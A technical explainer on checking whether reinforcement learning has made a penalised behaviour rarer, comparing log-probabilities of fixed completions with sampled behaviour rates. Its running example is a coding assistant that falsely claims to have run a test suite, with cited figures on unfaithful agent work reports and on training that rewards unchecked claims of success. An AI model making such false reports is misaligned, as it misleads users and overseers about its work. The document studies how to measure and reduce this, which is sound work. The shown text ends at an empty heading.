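# Measuring whether training has made a penalised behaviour less likely: log-probabilities of fixed completions versus sampled behaviour rates

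## What is being measured: a behaviour is a set of responses, not one string

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own output. The model writes responses to a prompt, a reward function scores each one, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers use it to teach skills such as programming, and also to discourage particular behaviours by lowering the score of any response that shows them. Afterwards, they need to check whether those behaviours have become rarer.

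Two methods are commonly used to check whether training has made a penalised behaviour less likely. One takes a fixed set of example responses that show the behaviour and computes the probability of each at successive stages of training. The other samples new responses from the model at each stage and counts how many show the behaviour. The results can disagree badly because the first method measures the probability of particular responses, while the second estimates how often the behaviour occurs in any form.

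### A coding assistant that claims to have run tests

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to fix a function that parses dates. The assistant edits the file but never runs the test suite, then reports, "I ran the test suite and all 14 tests pass." The developer penalises this behaviour by lowering the reward whenever the final report claims a test run that is missing from the assistant's command log.

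False reports of this general kind are common in real use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 reports from real coding sessions and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim about the agent's own work that the records contradicted or did not support. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. They found that 22.58% of those episodes involved misreported work, and that this share grew between February 2025 and April 2026 while the overall rate of such episodes fell.

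The narrower fault, claiming a test run that never happened, is harder to quantify. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, compared agents' final messages with their command logs, but counted false test claims together with two other reporting faults. Gemini CLI committed one of these three faults in five of eighteen runs and Claude Code in two, while most of the fourteen configurations committed none.

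Training can itself reinforce the habit. Yang, He and colleagues point out that if an evaluator accepts a claim of success without checking the records, it rewards the model for reporting success, whether or not the model did the work.

### Probability, token by token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler draws one token, appends it, and the model computes the next set of probabilities. The probability of a whole response y of T tokens is therefore a product:

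π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so practitioners take the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The resulting log-probability is measured in nats. When it falls by one nat, the response has become less probable by a factor of e, about 2.7.

A *rollout* is one complete response sampled from the model, including any reasoning and tool use along the way. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the model at one point in training, and each checkpoint has its own π. Text is *on-policy* for a checkpoint if that checkpoint sampled it, and *off-policy* if it came from an earlier model or another source, such as a person. The distinction is not sharp in practice. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) notes that the software that generates responses and the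 software that computes updates can give different token probabilities for identical weights, and that the copy of the model generating responses is often older than the one being trained.

In a basic policy-gradient update, the model samples a group of G rollouts for one prompt, the reward function gives each a score R, and the weights move in the direction (1/G) Σ (R(yᵢ) − R̄) ∇log π(yᵢ | x), where R̄ is the group's average score. ∇log π(yᵢ | x) is the change in the weights that raises the log-probability of rollout yᵢ fastest, so the update pushes up the probability of rollouts that scored above average and pushes down the probability of those that scored below it. If two of eight rollouts falsely claim that a test was run and score 0, while the other six score 1, the average is 0.75, so each false claim gets a weight of −0.75 and each of the others gets +0.25. If all eight made the false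 claim, every weight would be zero and the prompt would contribute nothing to the update. For a single token at a fixed position, *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) proves that a negative step applied directly to the model's token scores always lowers the probability of the sampled token. Responses that the model did not sample get no such direct push. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) explains that their probabilities change only because other responses gained probability or because the update generalised from similar text.

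### The behaviour rate

The developer's objection is not to one sentence. The assistant could equally well write "Everything passes on my end", or "Verified against the existing suite", or print a table of invented results. Let B be the set of all responses that show the behaviour, which here means every response that claims a test run that never took place. The *behaviour rate* is the total probability of that set:

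P(B) = Σ π(y | x), summed over every y in B

This is the chance that a rollout on prompt x shows the behaviour. The behaviour rate for a set of prompts is the average of the rates for the individual prompts. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods of sampling rare behaviours, defines a behaviour's probability by the same sum. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the rate for a single prompt its elicitation probability.

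Whether a response belongs to B can depend on more than its words. For example, "All 14 tests pass" may be accurate if the agent ran the tests, but is a false claim if it ran none. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, therefore gives its judge the complete log of tool calls and the file changes along with the final report. Among other things, the judge looks for claims of verification that the agent never performed. The benchmark doesn't count honest mistakes as deception, such as when an agent sees only passing tests and reports them accurately, but hidden tests later fail. A developer has to settle such boundary cases before training starts, because rates from different checkpoints can't be compared if the definition of B changes between them.

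The sum can be computed directly only in toy cases. Zhao and colleagues did so for a small model, DistilGPT2, by limiting responses to two tokens and defining a bad response as one containing a word from a fixed list of mostly swear words. Even then, they had to follow up about 50,000 possible first tokens. Longer responses are too numerous to add up. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) count more than 10¹² strings that differ from a given 50-token string in at most two tokens, for a vocabulary of 32,000. Those are only the near-copies, and B also contains reports that have almost no words in common.

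### Why one string can be so improbable

An *exemplar* is a fixed completion that shows the behaviour, which the developer scores at every checkpoint. Its *exemplar log-probability* is the natural logarithm of the probability that a checkpoint assigns to those exact tokens given their prompt.

For simplicity, suppose the prompt contains everything up to the closing report: the user's request, the edits, and a command log with no test run in it. Suppose also that one in five responses falsely claims a test run, so P(B) = 0.2. The exemplar is one such report, 40 tokens long. If its tokens have an average log-probability of −1.5 (a probability of about 0.22 per token), its total log-probability is 40 × (−1.5) = −60, and its probability is e⁻⁶⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻²⁷.

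The two figures are compatible because B contains an enormous number of strings. A rate of one in five would require about 2 × 10²⁵ strings as improbable as this one. Ordinary variation in wording can produce that many, because four or five plausible options at each of 40 positions give about 10²⁶ combinations.

A figure of 1.5 nats per token suits an exemplar that a person or another model wrote, but the figure is usually lower for text that the model samples itself. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effective number of plausible next tokens during generation. They found that alignment training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, cuts this number by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. In nats, the second drop is from about 2.5 per token to about 0.18. If the lower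 figure held for 40 tokens, a typical response would have a probability of roughly one in 1,500, which is far more than e⁻⁶⁰ but still far below one in five.

A single string can be improbable even when the model assigns a high probability to every token in it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) gives the example of a 50-token passage in which every token has a probability of 0.9, so the whole passage has a probability of about 0.005.

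The probability of a single string should be most informative for memorised text, since the model has one particular wording to reproduce. Cooper and colleagues prompted Llama 1 13B with a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and found that the exact continuation had a probability of 0.1431. Adding two near-identical continuations raised the total to 0.3579, and one of those two was more probable than the original. For some other passages, the exact text could not appear under their sampling rule, which admits only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, yet its near-copies together had a probability above 0.85. A false test report has no canonical wording, so its probability is likely to be spread even more thinly.

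Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) showed in *Surface Form Competition* that a correct answer can score poorly because its synonyms take some of the probability. For example, "computer" and "PC" compete for the same probability when a model answers a question.

### Two terms in one number

The probability of an exemplar splits exactly into a part that concerns the behaviour and a part that concerns the wording. Write π(y|B) for the probability of response y given that the response shows the behaviour. This is the *within-behaviour distribution*: it describes how the model divides its probability among the different ways of doing the same thing. By the definition of conditional probability, π(y|B) = π(y)/P(B) for any y in B (the prompt stays fixed, so the notation drops it). Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

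log π(y) = log P(B) + log π(y|B)

The first term on the right is the logarithm of the quantity the developer wants. The second reflects the choice of this phrasing over other phrasings of the same false claim. In the example, −60 = −1.6 − 58.4, so nearly all of the exemplar's score comes from the phrasing.

Halving the behaviour rate from 20% to 10% lowers the first term by only 0.7 nats, and cutting it from 20% to 1% lowers it by 3. If the exemplar's log-probability falls from −60 to −63 during training, the penalty may have removed 95% of the false claims without changing how the rest are worded. The same drop could also occur if the assistant makes false claims as often as before but has become less likely to use this phrasing, by less than a tenth of a nat per token. The second explanation is more likely in advance, because the wording term tends to fall during training whether or not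 the behaviour rate does.

### What each measurement answers

Exemplar scoring measures only whether one exact text has become less likely after one exact prompt. The measurement is precise and takes little compute. Han and Hu note that a model can score all the tokens of a given response in one forward pass but has to sample a response one token at a time. Jones and colleagues used the probability of one specific output in many of their experiments for this reason. They also warned that this probability may not reflect how often a model gives harmful instructions, because it excludes the same instructions in a different word order.

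Sampling responses and classifying them estimates P(B), how often the checkpoint produces the behaviour, which is what the developer wanted to know. The estimate is subject to sampling noise and classifier errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares two models this way. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final turn for each, and labelled the results automatically. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often, a difference in rate that OpenAI could not have measured with any collection of fixed strings.

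The developer of the coding assistant wants such an answer to decide what to do next. If the penalty has worked, it can stay as it is. If it has done nothing, the reason may be that too few rollouts show the behaviour for the update to act on. In the toy experiment by Zhao and colleagues, standard reinforcement learning cut the probability of bad outputs quickly at first and then made little further progress. The developer could reasonably try more rollouts on the prompts that provoke false claims.

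The penalty may also have moved the behaviour elsewhere. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves that when a handful of tokens hold nearly all the probability at some position, penalising one of them moves most of its lost probability to the others. Suppose the penalised token began "I ran the test suite". If the likely alternatives lead to "Confirmed against the test suite", the assistant is making the same false claim in new words, which is called paraphrase substitution, and P(B) has not changed. If they lead to "The fix now works in all cases", when the assistant has not checked this, P(B) has fallen, but a different false claim has replaced the first. Yang, He and colleagues sorted 339 unfaithful claims that agents had later admitted, and found that 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, as this second claim does,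 while only 6.2% misreported the outcome of a check. To detect this second kind of shift, a developer has to define the neighbouring claim as a separate set of responses and track its rate too.

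## Scoring fixed completions: how to do it and what it does well

Exemplar scoring needs only the saved checkpoints and a set of responses that show the behaviour. The arithmetic is simple, but whether the scores are meaningful depends on a few choices made at the start.

### The procedure

The developer samples several rollouts per prompt from the starting checkpoint, which is saved before the penalty takes effect, and classifies them. The developer then picks exemplars at random from the rollouts that show the behaviour.

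The next step is to save each exemplar as a list of token numbers, not as text. The same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way, and Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) note in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that converting tokens to text and back can change the sequence. Later checkpoints would then score a token sequence that the model never generated.

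Scoring takes one forward pass per exemplar. The developer gives the model the prompt and the exemplar together, then adds up the log-probabilities of only the exemplar's tokens, leaving out any command output because the assistant did not write it. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) likewise leaves tool output out of the likelihood but keeps it in the context. The developer should include the end-of-response marker at every checkpoint or at none. Without it, the sum is the log-probability that a response begins with the exemplar's text.

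Finally, the developer subtracts each exemplar's starting score. If π₀ is the starting checkpoint and π_k a later one, the change is

Δ_k(y) = log π_k(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

One exemplar may start at a log-probability of −9 and another at −40 because the second is longer or more oddly phrased. Once each exemplar's starting value is subtracted, a Δ of −2 means for either one that its exact text has become about 7.4 times less likely. The natural summary is the average Δ over all exemplars, though it tends to drift downwards during training even when the behaviour rate holds steady.

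### Where the exemplars come from

When the exemplars are drawn at random, the average describes the false claims that the starting model typically makes, whereas an average over the most blatant examples would describe only blatant claims. The developer also has to decide how to weight the prompts. Drawing from a single pool of all the false reports gives more weight to prompts that provoke more of them, while drawing the same number from each prompt weights the prompts equally. Either is reasonable, but two training runs are comparable only if both use the same rule.

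Hand-written exemplars are easy to obtain but harder to interpret than exemplars in the model's own words. A hand-written 40-token report like the earlier example has a starting log-probability of about −60, whereas one in the model's own words might start at about −7. Much of the hand-written report's score therefore comes from word choices the model would rarely make, and training can change the probabilities of those words for reasons unrelated to false claims. Hand-written exemplars are best used only when the starting model never shows the behaviour in the available rollouts.

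Other papers choose different fixed texts to answer different questions. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) takes the final model's responses to held-out prompts and scores them at earlier checkpoints, which shows when the final model's behaviour developed. Scoring the false claims that survive the penalty in the same way would show when those wordings started to become more likely. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) instead draws 500 examples from the training data, adds several variants of each response, and averages the log-probabilities separately for each type. Scoring text from the training data shows whether the updates changed the probability of the text they acted on. To find out whether the effect extended to new requests, the developer needs prompts that training did not use.

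### Summed or averaged over tokens

Many researchers divide the log-probability by the number of tokens so that long responses don't dominate the average. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this when it scores an earlier training dataset at later checkpoints, because the theory it tests is stated in terms of compression rate.

Dividing a completion's log-probability by its length can hide a drop in the likelihood of a penalised behaviour. Suppose training lowers the log-probabilities of two tokens in a 40-token report by three nats each and leaves the others unchanged. The report becomes about 400 times less likely, but the average per token falls by only 0.15 nats. If the exemplar also includes 560 tokens of reasoning whose log-probabilities don't change, the average falls by only 0.01 nats, which would be hard to see on a chart.

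Reinforcement learning often does concentrate its changes in a minority of tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B's next-token probabilities before and after training on verifiable rewards, at each position in the trained model's answers to competition maths problems. More than 83% of positions showed almost no change under one training method, and more than 98% under another. The changes were largest on average near the start of a response, with a smaller rise near the end. Training the model to imitate example answers altered many more positions. The experiment rewarded correct maths and did not penalise false claims, so the percentages may not carry over to the coding assistant. The summed change is still the safer main figure to report, with the per-token average as a supplement when exemplars differ greatly in length.

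It is better still to look at the individual tokens, which the forward pass has already scored. An invented example shows how to read them:

| Part of the exemplar | Starting score | Later score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | −1.2 | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| ran | −1.0 | −5.5 | −4.5 |
| the test suite | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| and all 14 tests | −3.1 | −3.2 | −0.1 |
| pass. | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Whole sentence | −6.2 | −10.9 | −4.7 |

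Each token's score is conditional on the text before it. The probability of "ran" after "I" has dropped from 37% to 0.4%, so the model has become less likely to start this claim. Given "I ran", the rest of the claim is as likely as before. If the drop had come at "I", the simplest explanation would have been that reports now open differently. Even a drop at "ran" isn't conclusive, because the model may now write "executed" instead. The developer can check this, because the same forward pass gives the probability of "executed" at that position.

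### When the model reasons before it answers

Many current models write a reasoning trace before their answer. If z is a trace and a is the closing report, the probability of the report is a sum over every trace that could have come before it:

P(a | x) = Σ π(z | x) × π(a | x, z), summed over all z

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) points out that this sum is intractable because there are far too many possible traces. Scoring the report directly after the prompt does not approximate the sum, because it gives the report's probability when the model skips its reasoning, which may never happen in use.

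A report can be likely because many traces lead to it, even if each trace is improbable. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) therefore writes an answer's probability as an average over sampled traces. The model generates K traces, stopping each where the reasoning ends, and scores the answer after each one. Suppose the reasoning mentions that no tests have run in four traces out of five, and the report "All 14 tests pass" has a probability of 0.001 after those traces and 0.1 after the rest. The report's overall probability is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.1, or about 0.021.

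The developer has to average the probabilities and then take the logarithm. Averaging the logarithms instead gives a lower bound, as *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) explains, and the bound is exact if every trace gives the answer the same probability. Here the bound corresponds to a probability of 0.0025, about eight times too low. Small samples also make the estimate unreliable. With eight traces, there is a one-in-six chance that none belongs to the group that makes the claim likely, and the estimate is then 0.001.

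Sampling new traces at every checkpoint also loses most of the compute savings of scoring fixed completions. Keeping the original trace as part of the exemplar takes less compute, and lets you report two scores, one for the trace and one for the report given the trace. The second score alone can mislead. If the trace already contains a plan to tell the user that the tests passed, the report may remain almost certain at every checkpoint, even as the model becomes much less likely to form such a plan.

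The same difficulty arises when the penalty changes the assistant's actions. The penalty might teach the assistant to run the tests, and false claims would then disappear from new rollouts. But each exemplar that consists only of a closing report still follows a command log with no test run in it, so its score might hardly change.

### A specific output, a keyword or repeated sampling

Jones and colleagues compared three ways to measure how readily a prompt produces an unwanted answer. The first is exemplar scoring, which measures the probability of a specific output. It takes little compute but covers only one wording.

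Their second measure is the probability of one informative keyword, given the prompt and the text that leads up to it. It takes no more computation than the first and gives higher probabilities because it covers a single word rather than a whole sentence. For the coding assistant, the developer could write the start of a report as far as "Test suite:" and measure the probability that the next word is "passed". Because the developer writes the opening, the result doesn't show how often the assistant would reach that point by itself.

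Repeated sampling comes closest to measuring what the developer wants to know, but it takes far more compute. Jones and colleagues computed probabilities for up to 100,000 prompts on each of 19 questions, using four models. For sampling, they cut the experiment to 10,000 prompts and one small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They drew 100 outputs per prompt, a million responses in total, and went up to 500 per prompt on questions where fewer than ten prompts had produced the behaviour. Their classifier only searched for a keyword anywhere in the response. A similar search for "tests pass" would also count honest reports, so the extra compute is worthwhile only with a classifier that can tell false reports from honest ones.

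### Why every checkpoint needs the same engine

Either the sampling engine, which generates responses during training, or the training engine, which computes the updates, can score exemplars. Their scores differ slightly because computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) attributes the disagreement to differences in the order of addition, in numerical precision and in how each engine combines operations.

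How much this matters depends on the set-up. Li and colleagues measured an average gap below 0.001 nats per token on small Qwen3 models when the sampling engine used BF16, a common 16-bit format. With 8-bit numbers, the gap was about 0.02 nats per token. Over a 40-token exemplar that adds up to 0.8 nats, slightly more than the effect of halving the behaviour rate. On long responses the total reached 8.9 nats, about three times the effect of cutting the rate from 20% to 1%. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the whole-response gap also grew with length under BF16. It was about 24 times smaller under FP16, a 16-bit format with finer precision.

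The engines disagree on some single tokens by much more than the averages suggest. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two engines' log-probabilities for up to 256 candidate tokens at each of 6,000 positions. In a conventional model, 0.003% of the candidates differed by more than 0.5 nats, and the largest difference was 1.00. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, 9.87% differed by more than 0.5 nats, and the largest difference was 10.47. A small rounding error can send a token to different sub-networks, and on average the engines chose differently in 3.69 of the 24 layers. Most of the 256 candidates are unlikely tokens, and Yu and colleagues show that the same disturbance barely changes the probability of a token the model is confident about. Exemplars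 sampled from the model should therefore be less affected by this noise than hand-written ones.

It is easy to mix the engines by accident. The sampling engine can report log-probabilities while it generates the exemplars, and a developer may be tempted to keep these as starting scores and use the training engine for later checkpoints. Li and colleagues split the resulting error into two parts. If p is the training engine's probability and q the sampling engine's, then

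log p_k(y) − log q₀(y) = [log p_k(y) − log p₀(y)] + [log p₀(y) − log q₀(y)]

The first bracket is the change the developer wants to measure, and the second is the gap between engines. If the gap stayed constant, the developer could measure it once and subtract it from every later score. Li and colleagues found that it stayed roughly constant over 40 training steps. However, *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the gap changes as the model trains, and Qi and colleagues saw it grow before training runs collapsed. A single correction is therefore risky on a long run.

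It is safer to score every checkpoint, including the starting one, with the same engine, number format and batch size. Batch size matters because it can change the order of addition even within one engine, as *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) explains. Scoring the starting checkpoint twice, with the exemplars in different batches, shows how much noise remains. The developer should also request raw log-probabilities, because some engines report them after discarding unlikely tokens, which would give any exemplar containing a discarded token a probability of zero.

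Users receive text from the sampling engine, so its scores describe the deployed model more closely. But using one engine consistently matters more than which engine the developer picks.

### What the method does well

With those precautions, exemplar scoring can detect very small changes, because each exemplar yields a number rather than the yes or no that a sampled response yields. Every checkpoint scores the same text, so differences in length and phrasing between exemplars largely cancel when comparing checkpoints.

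The method can detect the effect of a single update. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, sampled eight answers to each question in a set of maths problems and kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers. For each question they restored the original weights, made one update, and measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct answers. The change varied widely between questions, and some correct answers became less likely. They then repeated the updates without the penalties on wrong answers, which showed how much the penalties had contributed. The developer of the coding assistant could run the same comparison on the false test reports, long before a count of new responses showed any difference.

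Engine noise distorts measurements most when the changes are this small. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* examined the first ten steps of training a small Qwen3 model and found that 17.3% of token log-probabilities moved in the wrong direction given the reward, compared with none when the engines matched exactly.

Exemplar scoring also works when sampling finds no instances of the behaviour. If 1,000 rollouts from each of two checkpoints contain no false claims, the counts can't distinguish the checkpoints, but an exemplar might have a log-probability of −70 under one and −90 under the other. These scores don't give the behaviour rate at either checkpoint, but they show whether the exemplars are still becoming less likely or have started to become more likely again. Scores usually drift downwards, so a clear rise in the average deserves more attention than a fall of the same size.

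## Why fixed completions lose probability even when the behaviour does not

Exemplar scores tend to fall because the exemplars are drawn at random from the starting model's false reports, so most of them use wordings that were common at the start. If training changes the wording in any way, those wordings tend to lose probability to ones that used to be rarer, and the exemplar set contains few of the rarer ones. An exact formula gives the size of this error for any training method.

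### The error in an average of old exemplars

Fix one prompt, and write P₀(B) and P_k(B) for the behaviour rates at the starting checkpoint and at checkpoint k. An exemplar's log-probability is the sum of a behaviour term and a wording term at each checkpoint, so its change between them is

Δ_k(y) = log [P_k(B) / P₀(B)] + log [π_k(y|B) / π₀(y|B)]

The first term is the same for every exemplar. The second depends on how common that particular wording has become among false reports. Now average over exemplars that the developer draws at random from π₀(·|B), the false reports of the starting model. The average of the second term is minus a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

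KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

This gives the central identity:

mean Δ_k over old exemplars = log [P_k(B) / P₀(B)] − KL(π₀(·|B) ‖ π_k(·|B))

A KL divergence is never negative, because an average of logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average. Here the ratios π_k(y|B)/π₀(y|B) average at most 1 over the draws, so their logarithms average at most 0. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Apart from sampling noise, old exemplars therefore make the removal of the behaviour look at least as large as it is, and larger whenever the wording has changed.

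*From r to Q* (2024) derives the special case in which B contains every possible response. The rate is then 1 at both checkpoints and only the KL term remains, so a model's earlier responses become less likely on average under any later version that differs from it. The paper uses this to explain why direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses, can make the preferred responses less likely. A 2.8-billion-parameter model learned to summarise Reddit posts, first by imitating the preferred summaries and then through DPO. During DPO, both the preferred and the rejected summaries became less likely, although the gap between them widened. Without the imitation stage, the preferred summaries stayed above their starting probability. The identity explains the difference, because the preferred summaries resembled samples from the model at the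 start of DPO only when it had first been trained to imitate them.

### A worked example with two wordings

Suppose the coding assistant has only two ways to make its false claim, and training shifts it from one to the other.

| Wording of the false claim | Starting probability | Later probability | Log change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I ran the test suite and all 14 tests pass" | 0.15 | 0.01 | −2.71 |
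| "Confirmed against the test suite" | 0.05 | 0.18 | +1.28 |
| Either one (the behaviour rate) | 0.20 | 0.19 | −0.05 |

The behaviour rate has hardly changed. But three quarters of the old exemplars use the first wording, so the average change in their log-probability is 0.75 × (−2.71) + 0.25 × 1.28 = −1.71. A developer who took this as the change in the log of the behaviour rate would conclude that false claims had dropped from 20% of responses to under 4%.

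The average log-probability of old exemplars can even fall when the behaviour becomes more common. If the later rate had been 40%, with the two wordings in the same proportions as in the later column, the average would have fallen by 0.97 nats while the behaviour rate doubled.

### Exemplars from the later checkpoint err the other way

The developer can also sample false reports from checkpoint k and score them at both checkpoints. The derivation is the same, except that the average now runs over π_k(·|B), and the sign of the error flips:

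mean Δ_k over new exemplars = log [P_k(B) / P₀(B)] + KL(π_k(·|B) ‖ π₀(·|B))

In the example, about 95% of the new exemplars use the second wording, and their average change is +1.07. Taken at face value, this would mean that false claims had nearly tripled. The true change, −0.05, lies between the two averages.

Each average is therefore good evidence in one direction only. If old exemplars have become more likely on average, the behaviour rate has risen by at least that much, and if new exemplars have become less likely on average, it has fallen by at least that much. If the penalty had cut the rate from 20% to 2% and left the remaining claims evenly split between the two wordings, the new exemplars would average −2.16, which would show a fall of at least 88%. A developer who wants to show that a behaviour has become rarer should therefore score the false claims that the model still makes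 after training, as well as those that were penalised.

The bracket is often too wide to be useful for long responses, because KL divergence adds up over tokens. If the wording of a 600-token exemplar drifts by an average of 0.005 nats per token, the total error is 3 nats, as large as the effect of cutting the behaviour rate from 20% to 1%. Averaging the probability ratios instead of their logarithms would remove the error in principle (0.75 × 0.01/0.15 + 0.25 × 0.18/0.05 = 0.95, the exact ratio of the two rates). For long responses, however, a few rare exemplars dominate that average.

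### Conditions on the draw

Both formulas require the exemplars to be random draws from the distribution that the model assigns when it scores them. If they come from some other distribution q, the error becomes

KL(q ‖ π₀(·|B)) − KL(q ‖ π_k(·|B))

which can have either sign. The average for hand-written exemplars is therefore not a bound in either direction. With a steady behaviour rate, it rises if training moves the assistant's style closer to the developer's and falls if the style moves away.

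The sampler's settings matter for the same reason. A temperature below 1 sharpens the model's probabilities, and a temperature above 1 flattens them. If a single token decides between the two wordings, then at temperature 0.5 the first wording would make up 90% of the old exemplars instead of 75%, and their average change would be −2.31 instead of −1.71. Truncation, which stops the sampler from choosing unlikely tokens, could exclude the second wording entirely. The simplest remedy is to draw exemplars at temperature 1 without truncation, because raw log-probabilities describe that distribution. Removing duplicates also breaks the conditions, because it gives rare wordings the same weight as common ones.

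If users receive text sampled at temperature 0.7, the behaviour rate at that temperature is the one that matters to them. The identity still holds there, as long as the developer uses the adjusted probabilities both to draw the exemplars and to score them. Truncation is harder to handle this way, because a single exemplar containing an excluded token makes the average log-probability minus infinity.

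Pooling the false reports can give a very different result from drawing equal numbers per prompt. Suppose one prompt's rate falls from 40% to 20%, another's rises from 1% to 2%, and the wording of the false reports doesn't change. With equal numbers of exemplars from each prompt, the average change in log-probability is zero, although the average rate has fallen from 20.5% to 11%. If the developer instead samples equally often from both prompts and pools the false reports, 40 of every 41 exemplars come from the first prompt. The average change is then −0.66, close to the change of −0.62 in the logarithm of the average rate. The identity applies to the pool as a whole, with a KL term that also covers changes in which prompts provoke the behaviour. Equal numbers per prompt are better for measuring change on the typical prompt, while the pool is better for measuring change in the overall rate.

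### How a penalty moves probability between wordings

The identity shows that a change of wording biases the scores, but not why training would change the wording. Part of the reason is how a model computes token probabilities. At each position, it computes a number called a logit for every token. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of all the exponentials.

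When an update penalises a token, that token's logit falls and the others rise. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that each of the others rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them rises most. The table shows one deliberately large step against "Ran", which opened only 1% of these reports. All four openings lead to the same false claim.

| Opening word | Before | Change in logit | After |
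|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 0.900 | +0.90 | 0.957 |
| Checked | 0.060 | +0.06 | 0.028 |
| Verified | 0.030 | +0.03 | 0.013 |
| Ran | 0.010 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

"Checked" and "Verified" lose more than half their probability, even though the update raised their logits. *SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces such losses to the sum in the softmax denominator. Here that sum grows by a factor of 2.31, so a token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than log 2.31, or 0.84. Only the logit for "Confirmed" rises that much. Exemplars with any of the other three openings have become less likely, although the behaviour rate has not changed.

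*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) named this the squeezing effect and proved that, in a simple softmax classifier, the most likely option other than the penalised one always gains probability. The effect is stronger when one option already dominates and when the penalised option is already unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced the effect in a softmax classifier without a language model.

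The same step has a much smaller effect when it penalises the common word, "Confirmed". Its probability falls only from 0.900 to 0.886, and the other three openings all become slightly more likely. Reinforcement learning penalises text that the model has just sampled, which is mostly common text, so squeezing should be milder there than in training on text from elsewhere. Some squeezing remains because rare words are sometimes sampled and penalised too. A word with a probability of 1% appears at least once in about 8% of groups of eight rollouts.

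On-policy training can also spread the behaviour over more wordings. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO, a widely used version of the group-based update described earlier. Like the identity, its model of training separates the total probability of bad responses from how that probability is divided among different kinds. With a reward function that catches every kind, the total falls steadily, though more slowly once it is spread over many kinds. The most common kind loses share to the rarer ones, because training samples it most often and so penalises it most, and in the long run the shares even out. For the coding assistant, this would mean that old exemplars overstate how much of the behaviour has been removed, even when the penalty is working and covers every wording. However, the analysis treats each kind of response as a separate option, so it leaves out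 any effect that penalising one wording has on similar ones.

Squeezing concentrates probability on the dominant wording, while the process that Rad and colleagues describe spreads it more evenly among the penalised wordings. Both change how probability is distributed among wordings of the behaviour, so the average score of the old exemplars falls further than the behaviour rate.

### What happened to fixed texts in preference training

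Ren and Sutherland tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of fixed text while training small Pythia and Qwen models with DPO on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the training prompts, they scored the preferred and rejected responses, ChatGPT rephrasings of each, answers to other questions, and strings of shuffled words.

The rejected responses lost probability faster than their rephrasings did. Those rephrasings lost probability faster than rephrasings of the preferred responses, although neither set had appeared in training. The penalty therefore spread to similar text, but more weakly. For the coding assistant, this would mean that if an exemplar is close to a penalised report, the drop in its probability overstates the penalty's effect on other ways of making the same claim.

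Nearly everything they tracked became less likely, including the preferred responses. To find out where the probability had gone, they took the log-probability of the model's most likely token at every position in each preferred response. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. By comparison, ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses raised the log-probability of those responses from −130 to −90. The rise from −113 to −63 shows that the model's predictions became much more concentrated on their top choices. It doesn't measure the probability of any single sentence, because the top token can change between checkpoints.

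The pairs in this experiment were off-policy, and such text is usually improbable under the model being trained, which is where squeezing is strongest. Ren and Sutherland noted that a fixed set of texts is hard to track in on-policy preference training because the model's responses change from round to round. Their numbers are therefore better evidence about the direction of the drift in reinforcement learning than about its size.

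### Evidence from reinforcement learning

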